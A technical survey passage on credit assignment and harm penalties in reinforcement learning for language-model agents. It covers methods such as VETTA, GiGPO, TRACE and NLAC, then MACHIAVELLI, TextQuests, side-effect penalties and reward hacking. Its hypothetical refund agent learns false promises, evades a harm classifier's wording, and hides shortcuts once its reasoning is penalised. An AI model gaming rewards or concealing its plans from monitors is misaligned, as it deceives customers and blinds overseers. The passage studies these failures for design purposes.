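$$V(o, w_{1:j}) \leftarrow \begin{cases} V(o, w_{1:j+1}) & \text{if } j < n \\ R(o,a) + \gamma V(o') & \text{if } j = n \end{cases}$$

Here o is what the agent has observed, w_{1:j} are the first j tokens of the action, R is the action's reward, and o′ is the next observation. As the reward passes back, it is discounted between actions but not between tokens within an action.

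In two games with commands of five to ten tokens, POAD learned faster than both the naive token method and a method that credited whole commands. Its lead over the naive method was larger when the actions were programs, as the theory predicts for longer actions. Dropping the discount altogether would also remove the distortion, but training went much worse without a discount between actions.

Wen and colleagues also argue that choosing an n-token action one token at a time reduces the number of options from V^n to n × V, where V is the vocabulary size. This overstates the gain, because the value of each token still depends on all the tokens before it.

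### Adding token credit to turn credit

Two years later, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VETTA*, combined both kinds of credit. Their critic makes one prediction before each message and another before each token. From these they compute an advantage for every turn and every token. They let the turn's advantage set the average credit for the message, and use the token advantages only to shift credit between words:

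$$A_{k,j} = A_k^{\text{turn}} + \alpha\left(A_{k,j}^{\text{tok}} - \bar{A}_k^{\text{tok}}\right)$$

Here k is the turn, j is the token's position in it, Ā is the average token advantage in that message, and α sets how strongly the tokens differ. Suppose a three-token message has a turn advantage of 0.5 and token advantages of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8. With α = 1, the tokens receive 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, which still average 0.5. Adding the two advantages would give 0.6, 0.8 and 1.3, which average 0.9. The average rises because both advantages partly measure how good the whole message was.

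Subtracting the average made a large difference on WebShop, a simulated shopping site where an agent has to find and buy a product that fits a description. A 1.5-billion-parameter model succeeded in 72.8% of tasks with the formula above, against 55.0% with simple addition. It succeeded in 67.4% with only the token advantages and 59.8% with only the turn advantages. But the turn advantages alone reached 68.0% when the critic also learned only about turns, so the fairest estimate is that token credit adds about five points here.

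The gain over turn credit was usually smaller elsewhere. On ALFWorld, a seven-billion-parameter model succeeded in 95.5% of tasks with VETTA and 94.3% with Turn-PPO, which assigns credit to whole messages. On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, the figures were 52.2% and 50.7%. The largest gap was on one version of the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, where VETTA scored 84.9% and Turn-PPO 78.1%. Chen and colleagues repeated most of the tests with different random seeds but did not repeat the training, so gaps of one or two points may be due to chance.

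The critic can be small. VETTA builds its critic from only the first two of the language model's 28 layers, which cut the time spent on the critic by about 87% on ALFWorld and 91% on WebShop. Agents trained with the small critic also performed better than those trained with the full-sized one.

### Comparing attempts that pass through the same state

A critic is one more network to train, and its estimates can be wrong. Feng and colleagues avoid it by looking for situations that the agent met more than once. Their method, GiGPO, works like this:

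1. Make a group of attempts at the same task from the same starting point, as in GRPO.
2. Find the states that occur more than once, whether in different attempts or in the same one.
3. For each of these states, collect the actions that the agent took there.
4. Give each action its *discounted return*, the reward that followed it, reduced for every step of delay.
5. Subtract the average return of the actions taken in that state.

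The result is a step advantage, A^S, which joins GRPO's advantage for the whole attempt, A^E. *State2State* (2026) gives the sum as

$$A(a) = A^E(\tau) + \omega A^S(a)$$

where τ is the attempt and ω sets the weight of the step advantage.

Feng and colleagues give an example from WebShop. In one attempt, the agent reaches a page of search results, picks the wrong product, goes back, picks the right one and buys it. In another, it clicks "next page" and never finds the product. All three choices started from the same page, so GiGPO can rank them. With a discount of 5% per step, the right product has a return of 0.95, the wrong one 0.86 and "next page" 0. Subtracting the average leaves +0.35, +0.26 and −0.60.

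The ranking is right, but the wrong product gets nearly as much credit as the right one because the agent recovered from the mistake. Conversely, a good step in a failed attempt has a return of zero, even if it led to a state from which another attempt succeeded. Cheng and colleagues correct this with GraphGPO, which joins all the attempts into one map of states and credits each step by how close it brings the agent to success along the shortest route found in any attempt.

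Feng and colleagues reported gains over GRPO of more than 12 points on ALFWorld and 9 on WebShop with a seven-billion-parameter model. The size of these gains depends heavily on who trains the baseline. The table gives success rates in percent for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Feng and colleagues did the original runs, and Cheng and colleagues did the later runs and those for GraphGPO.

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
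|---|---|---|
| GRPO, original runs | 72.8 | 56.8 |
| GRPO, later runs | 77.9 | 71.4 |
| GiGPO, original runs | 86.1 | 67.4 |
| GiGPO, later runs | 90.9 | 73.8 |
| GraphGPO | 92.7 | 78.7 |
| VETTA | 91.9 | 73.8 |

In the later runs, GiGPO's lead over GRPO on WebShop shrinks from 10.6 points to 2.5. Chen and colleagues took their GRPO and GiGPO figures for ALFWorld and WebShop from the original paper. If VETTA is compared with the later GiGPO runs instead, its lead falls from 5.8 points to 1.0 on ALFWorld and from 6.4 to zero on WebShop. On ALFWorld, step credit clearly helps in both sets of runs, but the ranking of the newer methods is uncertain.

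GiGPO also needs states that recur. *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that somebody has to supply a test of whether two states are equivalent. Such a test is easy to write for web pages and rooms. For the refund agent, the state includes the conversation so far, and two conversations are rarely identical after the first reply. A state that occurs once gets no step advantage, so GiGPO would mostly reduce to GRPO. Leaving the conversation out of the state would create more matches, but GiGPO would then compare replies to calm customers with replies to furious ones. Grouping messages by meaning, as ARIA does, is a compromise with similar risks.

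### Measuring progress towards a known answer

Agents that search the web for an answer seldom see the same pages in the same order. *TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates the value of each state from the correct answer, which the designer knows during training. After every tool call, a frozen copy of the original model reads everything the agent has done and found so far. TRACE then computes the probability that this copy would produce the correct answer next, which rises when the agent finds a useful page.

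Let ℓ_k be the average log-probability per token of the correct answer after k tool calls. The remaining gap is d_k = −ℓ_k + 0.1, where the small constant keeps it above zero. The credit for the next call is

$$\delta_k = \log \frac{d_k}{d_{k+1}}$$

Suppose the gap is 3.0 at the start, 3.0 after a useless search, 0.75 after the agent opens the right page and 1.0 after it opens a misleading one. The three calls earn 0, +1.39 and −0.29. They add up to 1.10, which is log(3.0/1.0), so the total depends only on the gap at the start and the end, and an agent can't raise it by adding useless searches.

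A search may find only a link, with the evidence appearing when the agent opens the page. TRACE therefore averages each call's credit with that of the next two calls, giving later calls less weight. The useless-looking search in the example would then earn 0.38, which is fair if it turned up the link to the right page. Averaging removes the exact guarantee against padding. TRACE adds the averaged credit, with a small weight, to GRPO's advantage for the final answer.

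Tao and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models on search questions that required several documents. On BrowseComp-Plus, a test of long searches in a fixed collection of documents, the four-billion-parameter model scored 7.2% before training, 30.0% after GRPO and 35.6% after TRACE. The 30-billion-parameter model scored 8.4%, 36.4% and 42.6% in the same three conditions. Most of the improvement came from training on the final answer, and TRACE added about six points. Each figure comes from a single training run, but TRACE also beat GRPO on the other three benchmarks at both sizes.

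GiGPO did worse than GRPO in the same experiments, averaging 26.5% against GRPO's 29.5% for the smaller model and 29.7% against 32.5% for the larger. A likely reason is that long searches lack repeated states.

TRACE works only when the right answer is short and known. There are many good replies to the customer at 35 days, and the probability of any one of them is a poor measure of how the conversation is going. Tao and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest other measures of progress, such as running a partly finished program. For the refund agent, a designer could track the probability of the correct tool call, but an honest refusal may not involve a tool call.

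### Finding the words behind a judge's verdict

A judge can score a reply that has no single right answer, and Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Grad2Reward*, use its internal calculations to divide that score among the tokens. The judge reads a reply and one criterion from a rubric, then answers "true" or "false". To a language model, each token is a list of numbers, its embedding e_t. The gradient of the verdict's log-probability with respect to those numbers measures how sensitive the verdict is to that token. Multiplying the two gives the token's contribution, which determines its share of the reward r:

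$$b_t = e_t^{\top}\, \nabla_{e_t} \log p_{\text{judge}}(z \mid x, y, c), \qquad r_t = r \cdot \frac{\exp(b_t/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(b_k/\tau)}$$

Here z is the verdict on reply y to prompt x under criterion c, and τ sets how unevenly the reward is spread. The shares add up to the original reward, and computing them takes one backward pass through the judge.

On HealthBench's medical questions, GRPO with one score per reply raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 32.2% to 39.5%, while token rewards raised it to 44.5%. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 45.5% to 47.8% with one score per reply and to 51.1% with token rewards. The gains on three other sets of questions were mostly smaller. The judge was a frozen copy of the model before training, and replacing it with a 30-billion-parameter judge raised the 44.5% only to 45.9%. The method of measuring contributions matters, because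 using only the size of each gradient gave 38.0% or 38.7% on HealthBench, no better than one score per reply.

The formula for the advantage has the side effect of favouring early tokens regardless of their quality. Each token is credited with its own reward plus those of all later tokens, and training then subtracts the average over every token in the group. If four tokens have shares of 0.1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, their totals are 1.0, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1. Even if every reply in the group has these shares and gets full marks, the first two tokens end up above the average and the last two below it. The results suggest that this did little harm on these tasks.

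A more serious limit is that the gradient shows which words influenced the verdict, not whether the verdict was right. The weak judge in the earlier refund example mistook "I really want to make this right for you" for an offer of a remedy. Token rewards could concentrate the undeserved credit on those words, and the agent might learn to use such phrases in place of a remedy faster than it would from a single score. Zhang and colleagues tested only single replies and left tasks with several turns to future work.

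### A critic that writes its verdict

An advantage of +0.5 makes a message more likely but contains no hint of how to improve it. Hong and colleagues replace the number with text. In Natural Language Actor-Critic, or NLAC, one language model plays every role, with a different prompt for each:

1. The agent proposes an action.
2. The model predicts in a short summary what will happen if the agent takes it, and how the task will end.
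3. The model writes a critique based on one or more of these predictions, stating whether the action is the best choice and why.
4. The model rewrites the action in the light of the critique.
5. Training makes the rewritten action more likely as the agent's first proposal.

In one example, a customer asks for "a couple of exchanges", but the shop allows only one change to an order. When the agent is about to exchange the first item, the critic predicts that the second exchange will then fail. In the rewritten action, the agent asks the customer to confirm that nothing else needs changing. A low score at the end of this conversation would not have revealed the mistake.

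The critic has to learn what really happens, and it does so one step at a time. Training takes a recorded action and the event that followed it, and has the model predict the rest of the task from there. The model merges the real event and the prediction into one description, with more emphasis on the real event. It then learns to produce that description before the event has happened. This is the same idea as updating a Q-value from the value of the next position, with text in place of numbers. The two training losses are

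$$\mathcal{L}_1 = D_{\text{KL}}\big(\mathcal{B}_L M_{\bar\theta}(\cdot \mid s,a) \,\|\, M_\theta(\cdot \mid s,a)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_2 = -\log \pi_\theta(a^r \mid s)$$

M_θ is the model's prediction, and B_L M is the merged description from a slowly changing copy of the model. The second loss trains the policy π_θ to write the revised action a^r directly. Both losses need only single steps, so NLAC can reuse old conversations, while GRPO needs new ones.

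Revision also avoids searching 10^250 strings for the one with the highest value. NLAC evaluates one string and uses the critique to try to write a better one. The revision is not guaranteed to be the best possible action, or even an improvement. Hong and colleagues expect repeated revision to approach the best action, but they used only one round.

Their theory assumes that, for any policy and state, the critiques of all possible actions form a *totally ordered set*, meaning that of any two critiques, one is at least as good as the other. They consider this a mild assumption because a program could convert each critique to a number according to how positive it sounds. They prove that if training converges and some further assumptions hold, the ranking of critiques matches the ranking of true Q-values.

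Ranking critiques correctly is hard. One critique might fault a reply for being curt, while another mildly notes that a reply breaks the refund policy. The second critique could sound more positive even though its reply is worse. Hong and colleagues found a version of this problem in NLRL, an earlier method with written evaluations. The evaluations were almost always positive, which made them useless for choosing between actions. The researchers suspect that this was partly due to the model's tendency to flatter.

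They tested NLAC on the guessing game Twenty Questions, on customer service tasks from *τ-bench* and on competition mathematics. The agents trained on retail tasks only, so the airline tasks test whether their skills transfer. "Best of four" means sampling four actions and training on the one with the most positive critique. The figures are percentages of tasks solved, averaged over three runs:

| Model and method | Twenty Questions | Retail | Airline | Mathematics |
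|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, GRPO | 18.4 | 32 | 11 | 52.5 |
| 7 billion, best of four | 24.2 | 29 | 19 | 56.4 |
| 7 billion, NLAC | 26.0 | 42 | 22 | 56.2 |
| 32 billion parameters, GRPO | 25.6 | 49 | 39 | 71.8 |
| 32 billion, best of four | 31.4 | 51 | 36 | 71.2 |
| 32 billion, NLAC | 32.1 | 56 | 43 | 72.7 |

Revising an action worked better than choosing among four candidates on every task with several turns, and the gap was largest on the retail tasks, where replies are free text. NLAC's advantage over numerical methods was much smaller with the larger model. With that model, PPO scored 52% on the retail tasks and 41% on the airline tasks, four and two points behind NLAC. NLAC gained little over the other methods on mathematics problems, because they take a single turn and the critic has no later events to predict.

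According to Hong and colleagues, the main weakness is that the base model must be able to predict plausible consequences and revise its own actions, and it may fail at both on very complex tasks. The refund agent's critic can also predict only the kinds of consequences that appear in its training data. If those records end when the customer leaves happy, the critic will predict a happy customer after a false promise, and the agent's revised message may include such a promise.

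### Does higher success mean better decisions?

If training on final results worked by improving each decision, a trained agent should choose better than the original model in the same situation. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* They trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GRPO, then gave the trained and original models the same situations, half drawn from each model's attempts. Each model chose 16 actions per situation. In FrozenLake, a game of crossing a grid without falling into a hole, they calculated the exact value of each move. In DeepCoder-MT, where the agent writes a program over several tries, they scored each version of the program by the share of tests it passed.

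The trained model solved more tasks, but it chose better in only 42.8% of FrozenLake situations and 46.8% of programming situations. On the programming tasks, the average score for single steps fell by 0.097 during training, while the reward for whole attempts rose by 0.331.

The improvement was in recovering from mistakes. When Zhu and colleagues inserted an error just before the comparison, the trained model chose better than the original in 65.7% of FrozenLake situations and 67.3% of programming ones. After these errors, it completed 51.3% of FrozenLake tasks, compared with 38.6% for the original, and 38.5% of programming tasks, compared with 22.9%.

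These measures may understate the trained model's decisions. A program that fails most tests can still produce an error message that helps with the next try. The FrozenLake values assume perfect play afterwards, so they may undervalue a cautious move that suits an imperfect player. But an agent that relies on recovery needs time to recover, and the results under tight limits support that reading. Zhu and colleagues allowed each agent either a quarter of the usual number of turns or all of them, and counted the tasks that it solved at least once in eight attempts (in percent):

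| Task | Original, quarter | GRPO, quarter | Original, full | GRPO, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 30.3 | 28.7 | 61.6 | 72.4 |
| Programming | 34.0 | 29.2 | 48.3 | 59.0 |
| Tool calls | 3.0 | 2.5 | 26.4 | 30.2 |
| Database queries | 23.1 | 23.1 | 33.5 | 46.0 |

Giving credit to individual steps helped only where states were easy to compare. With a quarter of the turns, GiGPO raised the FrozenLake score from GRPO's 28.7% to 38.4%, but raised the tool-call score only from 2.5% to 3.4%. With an eight-billion-parameter model and the full number of turns, GiGPO did worse than GRPO on all four tasks.

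A simpler change worked more reliably. In BudgetMix, Zhu and colleagues vary the number of turns allowed during training, tell the agent how many remain, and give no reward if it runs out. This raised scores by an average of 7.5 points across both model sizes and three training methods when the agent had a quarter of the turns, and by about one point when it had all of them. The quality of individual steps also stopped falling.

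A limit on turns would discourage the refund agent from wasting a customer's time, but it would not teach the agent to avoid errors that it can correct quickly. Looking up the wrong order does little harm, because the agent can try again. But if it pays the wrong customer, a later correction may satisfy the database check without getting the money back.

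## Penalising harmful actions that nobody listed in advance

Some of the refund agent's mistakes can't be undone, so training should make them rare. Penalising each output on a forbidden list fails for free text because the same act can take so many forms. If the shop forbids the sentence "I've issued your refund" when there is no refund, the agent can write "the money is on its way" instead, or make the promise in Spanish. A false promise made up of ten phrases, each with three interchangeable wordings, has 3^10, or 59,049, versions. Similarly, an agent that may not use the delete command can erase a file's contents by overwriting them with nothing.

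A list of banned wordings also catches harmless text. Banning the word "refund" would stop the agent from honestly telling a customer that it can't give one. And training shifts the agent from listed wordings to unlisted ones that still earn the reward.

Designers have three broad alternatives to listing harmful actions in advance. They can label actions by the kind of harm they do, as negative rubric criteria do for single replies. They can penalise changes to the world, whatever action caused them. Or they can limit expected harm and train the agent to maximise reward within that limit.

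### Labels in a game's source code

Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021), in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, labelled harm in 25 text adventures from the 1980s, including Zork. They attached the labels to the games' source code instead of to commands. A team of students spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines and marking the ones where something morally significant happens. If "take egg" and "grab the egg" run the same code, one label covers both, along with any other wording that runs it.

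Each label records whether the event is good or bad, whether it affects the player or others, and how serious it is on a scale from 1 to 3. Murder is a 3, theft a 2 and attempted theft a 1. The games' own scoring often gave no penalty for harmful actions or awarded points for them. In expert walkthroughs, 17.2% of the actions that earned points were immoral by these labels.

The researchers then tried to steer CALM, the agent that chooses among commands proposed by GPT-2. A classifier trained on everyday moral judgements read each command as a short sentence, such as "I take egg." If its score f(a) for how immoral the command was exceeded a threshold τ, the agent lowered its estimate of the command's value:

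$$Q'(c, a) = Q(c, a) - 10 \cdot \mathbf{1}[f(a) > \tau]$$

Here c is the situation and Q is the agent's own estimate. Subtracting 10 effectively bans the command. For comparison, Hendrycks and colleagues also left the estimate alone and took 0.5 off the reward each time the agent did something immoral. They tested both methods with the classifier and with the true labels, which show what a perfect classifier could achieve. Harm in the table is the total seriousness of harmful actions towards others in one episode:

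| Method | Harm | Game completed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 3.13 | 3.68 |
| Reward penalty, classifier | 2.15 | 3.68 |
| Value penalty, classifier | 1.90 | 3.64 |
| Reward penalty, true labels | 1.26 | 3.64 |
| Value penalty, true labels | 0.13 | 3.52 |
| Expert walkthrough | 14.12 | 100 |

With the classifier, the value penalty reduced harm by 39%. The paper's text gives 64%, which doesn't match its figures. About half of the reduction came from two games, *Starcross* and *Moonmist*, and harm rose in three others.

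The value penalty worked better partly because the agent doesn't have to commit a harmful act to learn that it is bad. A reward penalty works only after the agent has tried the act, and a penalty of 0.5 is small if the act earns several points. But a reward penalty can take the consequences into account. The classifier read only the command, which isn't enough to tell whether "open door" is a burglary. A classifier that read only the refund agent's messages would have the same problem, since "I've issued your refund" is a lie only if the shop's records show no refund.

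The penalties reduced scores by almost nothing, but this is weak evidence that agents can behave well without losing score. The agents completed less than 4% of the games, so they rarely reached the places where harmful actions earn points. The expert walkthroughs include few unnecessary immoral actions but still involve far more total harm than the agents did, because finishing the games requires some harmful actions.

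Labelling code works here because the game's parser reduces every text to a limited number of events. A shop could label the code of its refund tool in the same way, since a payment to the wrong account is the same event whatever text the agent used to make it. It can't do this for messages, because their effects depend on how the customer thinks, and there is no code for that to label.

### What good behaviour cost in points

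MACHIAVELLI, which Pan and colleagues released in 2023, made the trade-off between points and harm easier to see. It consists of 134 text games with more than 572,000 scenes, in which the player picks actions from a list instead of typing them. Its labels cover 13 kinds of violation, such as deception, stealing and killing. They also cover *disutility* (lost well-being for other characters) and four kinds of power, including money and social influence.

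Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, compared ways of steering agents in ten of the games. They trained one DRRN agent per game for points alone. A second set of agents had an "artificial conscience", a penalty on the estimated value of harmful actions during training, much like the one in the 2021 study. The researchers' own method leaves a trained agent unchanged and mixes its choices with a classifier's:

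$$\pi(a) = (1 - \alpha)\, P_{\text{agent}}(a) + \alpha\, P_{\text{classifier}}(a)$$

P_classifier gives a high probability to actions that look free of one chosen kind of harm, and α sets its weight. Points in the table are percentages of the points available, and the other columns are scaled so that a random player scores 100:

| Agent | Points | All violations | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.0 | 100 | 100 |
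| Trained for points | 29.7 | 162 | 142 |
| Penalty during training | 27.7 | 106 | 98 |
| Classifier at half weight | 15.6 | 100 | 79 |
| Classifier alone | 11.9 | 95 | 65 |

In the two classifier rows, each "all violations" figure is an average over agents that each steered away from one kind of harm. The "deception" figure comes from the agent that steered away from deception.

Mujtaba and colleagues present their classifier method as better aligned than the penalty during training. Their method needs no retraining and is better at reducing one chosen harm, but the training penalty seems to offer the better tradeoff overall. The penalty lowered the score by 2 points and cut violations by 56, whereas the classifier at half weight lowered the score by 14 points and cut violations by 62. When the classifier alone determined the actions, the agent scored no better than a random player. Results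 also varied widely between games. For the agent trained for points, the standard deviation for most kinds of harm was about as large as the average.

Steering an agent away from one harm can also push it towards another. Agents that killed and fought less tended to deceive and spy more, probably because lying is often the alternative to violence in the games. If the shop penalises only explicit false promises, the refund agent may turn to vague assurances that mislead the customer just as effectively.

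Labelling actions by kind of harm covers many more actions than a list of strings does, but someone still has to list the kinds in advance. MACHIAVELLI includes a category for broken promises and an "other" category for wrongdoing that fits nowhere else. Mujtaba and colleagues kept only the ten most frequent kinds of violation, which excluded both. A shop that copied their selection would have no label specifically for broken promises.

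### Progress and harm in TextQuests

*TextQuests* reuses the 25 games that Hendrycks and colleagues labelled, with language models as the players. A model writes brief reasoning and a command at each step, for up to 500 steps, and can return to any earlier position. Its instructions are to finish the game and do not include avoiding harm.

The benchmark has two measures. *Progress* is the largest share of necessary milestones that the model reaches, which tracks completion better than the games' points do. *Harm* is the total seriousness of the harmful actions it takes. Both are averages over the 25 games. Each model played once without hints and once with the official hint booklets:

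| Model | Progress, no hints (%) | Progress, hints (%) | Harm, no hints | Harm, hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.8 | 70.0 | 17.2 | 21.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 33.9 | 68.0 | 19.1 | 22.1 |
| Grok 4 | 31.2 | 61.4 | 30.4 | 31.4 |
| o3 | 30.9 | 60.4 | 18.7 | 17.2 |
| Kimi K2 | 10.5 | 19.7 | 8.3 | 9.0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4.8 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 7.0 |

These models date from 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to what the current ones would do.

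Models that got further usually did more harm, which is expected because the games sometimes require harm. But progress doesn't fully explain the differences between models. Grok 4 and o3 got about equally far, yet Grok 4 did well over 1.5 times as much harm as o3. With hints, o3 made twice as much progress and did slightly less harm than without them.

Harm also kept growing when progress stalled. When the runs continued from 500 to 800 steps, Gemini 2.5 Pro's progress without hints rose only from 23.2% to 25.4%, but its harm rose from 15.9 to 39.8. Its harm grew by about 3 units per 100 steps in the first 500 steps and about 8 per 100 in the last 300. A stuck agent may try anything, so a designer should look at harm in failed attempts as well as successful ones. *TextQuests* recommends dividing harm by the number of steps when runs differ in length.

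Nobody penalised the models for harm in these games, so the scores measure how they behave when told only to win. The models may also have treated the games as fiction, where robbing a character hurts no real person. Harm in a game is therefore weak evidence about how a model would treat a real customer.

### Penalising changes to the world

A *side-effect penalty* measures how much an action changes what is possible afterwards, so it doesn't need a list of harms or depend on how the action is worded.

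*Relative reachability*, which Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018, penalises an agent for making states of the world harder to reach:

$$d = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(b, s) - R(s_t, s),\; 0\big)$$

S is the set of all states, s_t is the current state, and b is a baseline, such as the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing. R(b, s) measures how easily one can get from b to s. It is 1 if s is available at once, lower if s takes longer to reach, and 0 if s is out of reach. Training subtracts a multiple of the penalty d from the reward.

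Suppose the shop has one purchase record, which either exists or has been permanently deleted, and one complaint, which is either open or closed. All four possible states are reachable at the start. If the agent deletes the record, the two states in which it exists become unreachable. Ignoring small differences in how long each state takes to reach, the penalty is 2/4, or 0.5. Under the same simplification, closing the complaint incurs no penalty, because somebody can reopen it.

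*Attainable utility preservation*, from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, avoids going through every state. The designer picks a few extra goals, which can be arbitrary, and the agent learns how well it could achieve each one. The penalty for an action is the average change in those abilities, compared with doing nothing at that step:

$$\text{penalty}(s,a) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big|\, Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing) \,\big|$$

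Q_i is the value of action a for goal i, and ∅ means doing nothing. If the agent could achieve three goals to degrees 0.6, 0.5 and 0.8 by waiting, and 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 after deleting the record, the penalty is (0 + 0.4 + 0.5)/3, or 0.3. The formula uses the absolute difference, so it also penalises gains. For example, it would penalise an agent for giving itself permission to approve any refund, because the agent could then achieve more of its goals. Relative reachability counts only losses, so it would not penalise this.

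If the baseline for the penalty were a world in which the agent had never acted, the agent could earn its reward for issuing a refund and then cancel the refund to reduce the penalty. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that step removes this incentive.

Neither method seems to have been tried in training an agent that writes text. As Hendrycks and colleagues noted in 2021, researchers had studied side effects in simple grid worlds and control problems. In such environments, a program can compute which states the agent can still reach. The state of a conversation is much harder to define. If it includes the transcript, the agent can never unsay anything, so an honest message is as irreversible as a lie. A false promise doesn't change the state, and so isn't penalised, if the state includes only the shop's records. The state would have to include what the customer believes, which the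 shop can't observe.

These penalties are also about the same for right and wrong changes of the same size, such as paying $40 to the right customer or to the wrong one. The main reward has to distinguish between them, and the penalty has to be small enough not to discourage refunds that the shop owes.

Side-effect penalties are better suited to agents that run commands, because software can compare files and records before and after an action. Requiring the final database to match the correct one exactly already works as a crude side-effect penalty, because any extra change makes the attempt fail. However, someone has to specify the correct final database for every task, which a proper side-effect penalty would not require.

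### The arithmetic of an imperfect classifier

For messages, a designer usually has to rely on a classifier or judge to recognise harm, and it will make mistakes. Suppose a harmful shortcut adds 0.3 to the reward for a task, and every action the classifier flags incurs a penalty of 0.5. If the classifier catches the shortcut 80% of the time, the expected penalty is 0.4, which outweighs the gain. If it catches the shortcut only half of the time, the expected penalty falls to 0.25, and the agent can expect a higher reward from taking the shortcut.

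False alarms limit how far a designer can raise the penalty. If the classifier flags 5% of harmless actions, an agent that takes forty harmless actions gets two flags on average. Those two penalties add up to 1.0, which cancels the whole reward for finishing, so the agent earns no more on average than it would by doing nothing.

Both conditions fit into one line. Let g be the value of the shortcut, d the share of harmful actions that the classifier catches, f the share of harmless actions that it flags, n the number of actions in an honest attempt and R the reward for finishing. A penalty λ deters the shortcut and still leaves honest work worth doing only if

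$$\frac{g}{d - f} \;<\; \lambda \;<\; \frac{R}{n f}$$

The left side uses d − f because the harmless action that the agent would otherwise take also has some chance of a flag.

| Harm caught | Harmless actions flagged | Penalties that work, for 40 actions |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | 0.40 to 0.50 |
| 50% | 5% | None |
| 50% | 1% | 0.61 to 2.50 |
| 80% | 1% | 0.38 to 2.50 |

If a classifier raises few false alarms, the penalty can be large enough to deter the shortcut even if the classifier misses half of the harm. In a long task, reducing false alarms may therefore help more than catching more harm.

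The classifiers of Mujtaba and colleagues had the opposite balance. Their deception classifier caught 85% of deceptive choices. But judging by its reported accuracy, it also flagged about 9% of harmless ones, and about seven in ten of its alarms were false. At a penalty of 0.5, forty harmless actions would draw a total penalty of about 1.8, and no penalty size would satisfy both conditions. The researchers argue that false alarms matter less in their games because they only make the agent more cautious. That is reasonable when the classifier just helps rank the options in a scene, but it doesn't apply to a penalty that adds up over a long task.

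Group-based training reduces the problem slightly. GRPO compares attempts with one another, so if every attempt takes forty actions, the average penalty from false alarms cancels out. But the number of false flags still varies by chance between attempts, with a standard deviation of about 1.4. This moves the reward by about 0.7, which is large compared with the 1.0 difference between success and failure. If attempts differ in length, the penalty also favours short ones, including those in which the agent gives up.

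Setting a threshold reduces this noise. When Hendrycks and colleagues subtracted a penalty in proportion to the classifier's score, rather than only when the score exceeded a threshold, their agent completed less of the games (3.08% compared with 3.64%) and did more harm.

The arithmetic is optimistic because it treats the detection rate as fixed. Suppose there are five common ways to word a false promise, and the classifier always catches four and always misses one. If all five are equally common, it catches 80% of false promises. But training will favour the wording it misses, and once the agent uses only that wording, the detection rate is zero. Models have got round unit tests in a similar way. The shop would have to keep testing the classifier on the agent's newest messages and retrain it when the detection rate falls.

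### A limit on harm

With a fixed penalty, the designer has to decide in advance how much reward one unit of harm is worth. *Constrained* training replaces this price with a limit:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi[C] \le k$$

Here C is the harm done in one attempt and k is the most that the designer will accept on average. The usual method still subtracts λC from the reward, but it adjusts λ as training goes on:

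$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\hat{C} - k)\big)$$

Ĉ is the average harm in the latest batch of attempts, and η sets how fast λ adjusts. If the shop accepts 0.02 units of harm per conversation, the latest batch averages 0.10 and η is 0.5, then λ rises by 0.04. It keeps rising until harm falls to the limit, and it can come down if harm falls further. If the shop later doubles the reward for a solved complaint, a fixed penalty becomes half as strong relative to that reward, while λ adjusts automatically.

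Robotics researchers developed such methods to stop robots from damaging themselves while learning. Dai and colleagues applied the idea to chatbots in *Safe RLHF* (2023), using one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm.

A limit on average harm can still allow rare disasters. If one conversation in 1,000 does 10 units of harm and the rest do none, the average is 0.01, which is within the shop's limit of 0.02. The shop shouldn't rely on training to prevent harm that serious. The refund tool could instead block large payments that no manager has approved.

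The classifier's mistakes also affect the constraint. If it wrongly flags 5% of harmless actions, an honest agent that takes forty actions per conversation averages two flags, so it can't meet any limit below two. Under such a limit, the penalty would keep growing until the agent stopped doing its job. If the shop allows an average of 2.1 flags instead, an agent that learns to finish in twenty actions can commit one harmful act in every conversation and stay within the limit. Even if the classifier catches 80% of the harmful acts, the agent averages only 1.75 flags. Before setting a limit, the shop needs to know how often the classifier flags conversations that people have checked and found harmless.

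### When the penalty falls on the reasoning

A reasoning model often writes out its plans before it acts, and a designer might want to penalise harmful plans as well as harmful actions. Suppose the refund agent takes a harmful shortcut in 20 of 100 conversations and mentions it in its reasoning in 16 of those 20. The shop penalises these mentions, and after more training they appear in only 5 of 100 conversations. If the agent still takes 20 shortcuts, the share it doesn't mention has risen from 20% to 75%, even though the drop in mentions looks like a success.

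A model can reduce a penalty on its reasoning by no longer taking shortcuts or by no longer writing about them, and the second may be much easier to learn. The reasoning is free text too, so the model can always word a plan differently or leave it out.

The refund agent's designer could avoid this problem by scoring only the messages and tool calls, and reading the reasoning to find out what the score has missed. If the agent writes "promising a refund will end this conversation" in its reasoning, that is a useful warning, and penalising it might only teach the agent to make the false promise without writing the sentence first.

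## Testing whether the reward still measures what it should

Many of the rewards in the earlier examples look reasonable before training but would still teach the refund agent to make false promises. Theory suggests that designers can't expect a guarantee that an imperfect reward is safe to maximise, so they have to test rewards before and during training.

### When a proxy is guaranteed to be safe

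Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare a proxy reward, which training uses, with the true reward, which measures what the designer wants. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the average totals that a policy π earns under the two rewards. The rewards are *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

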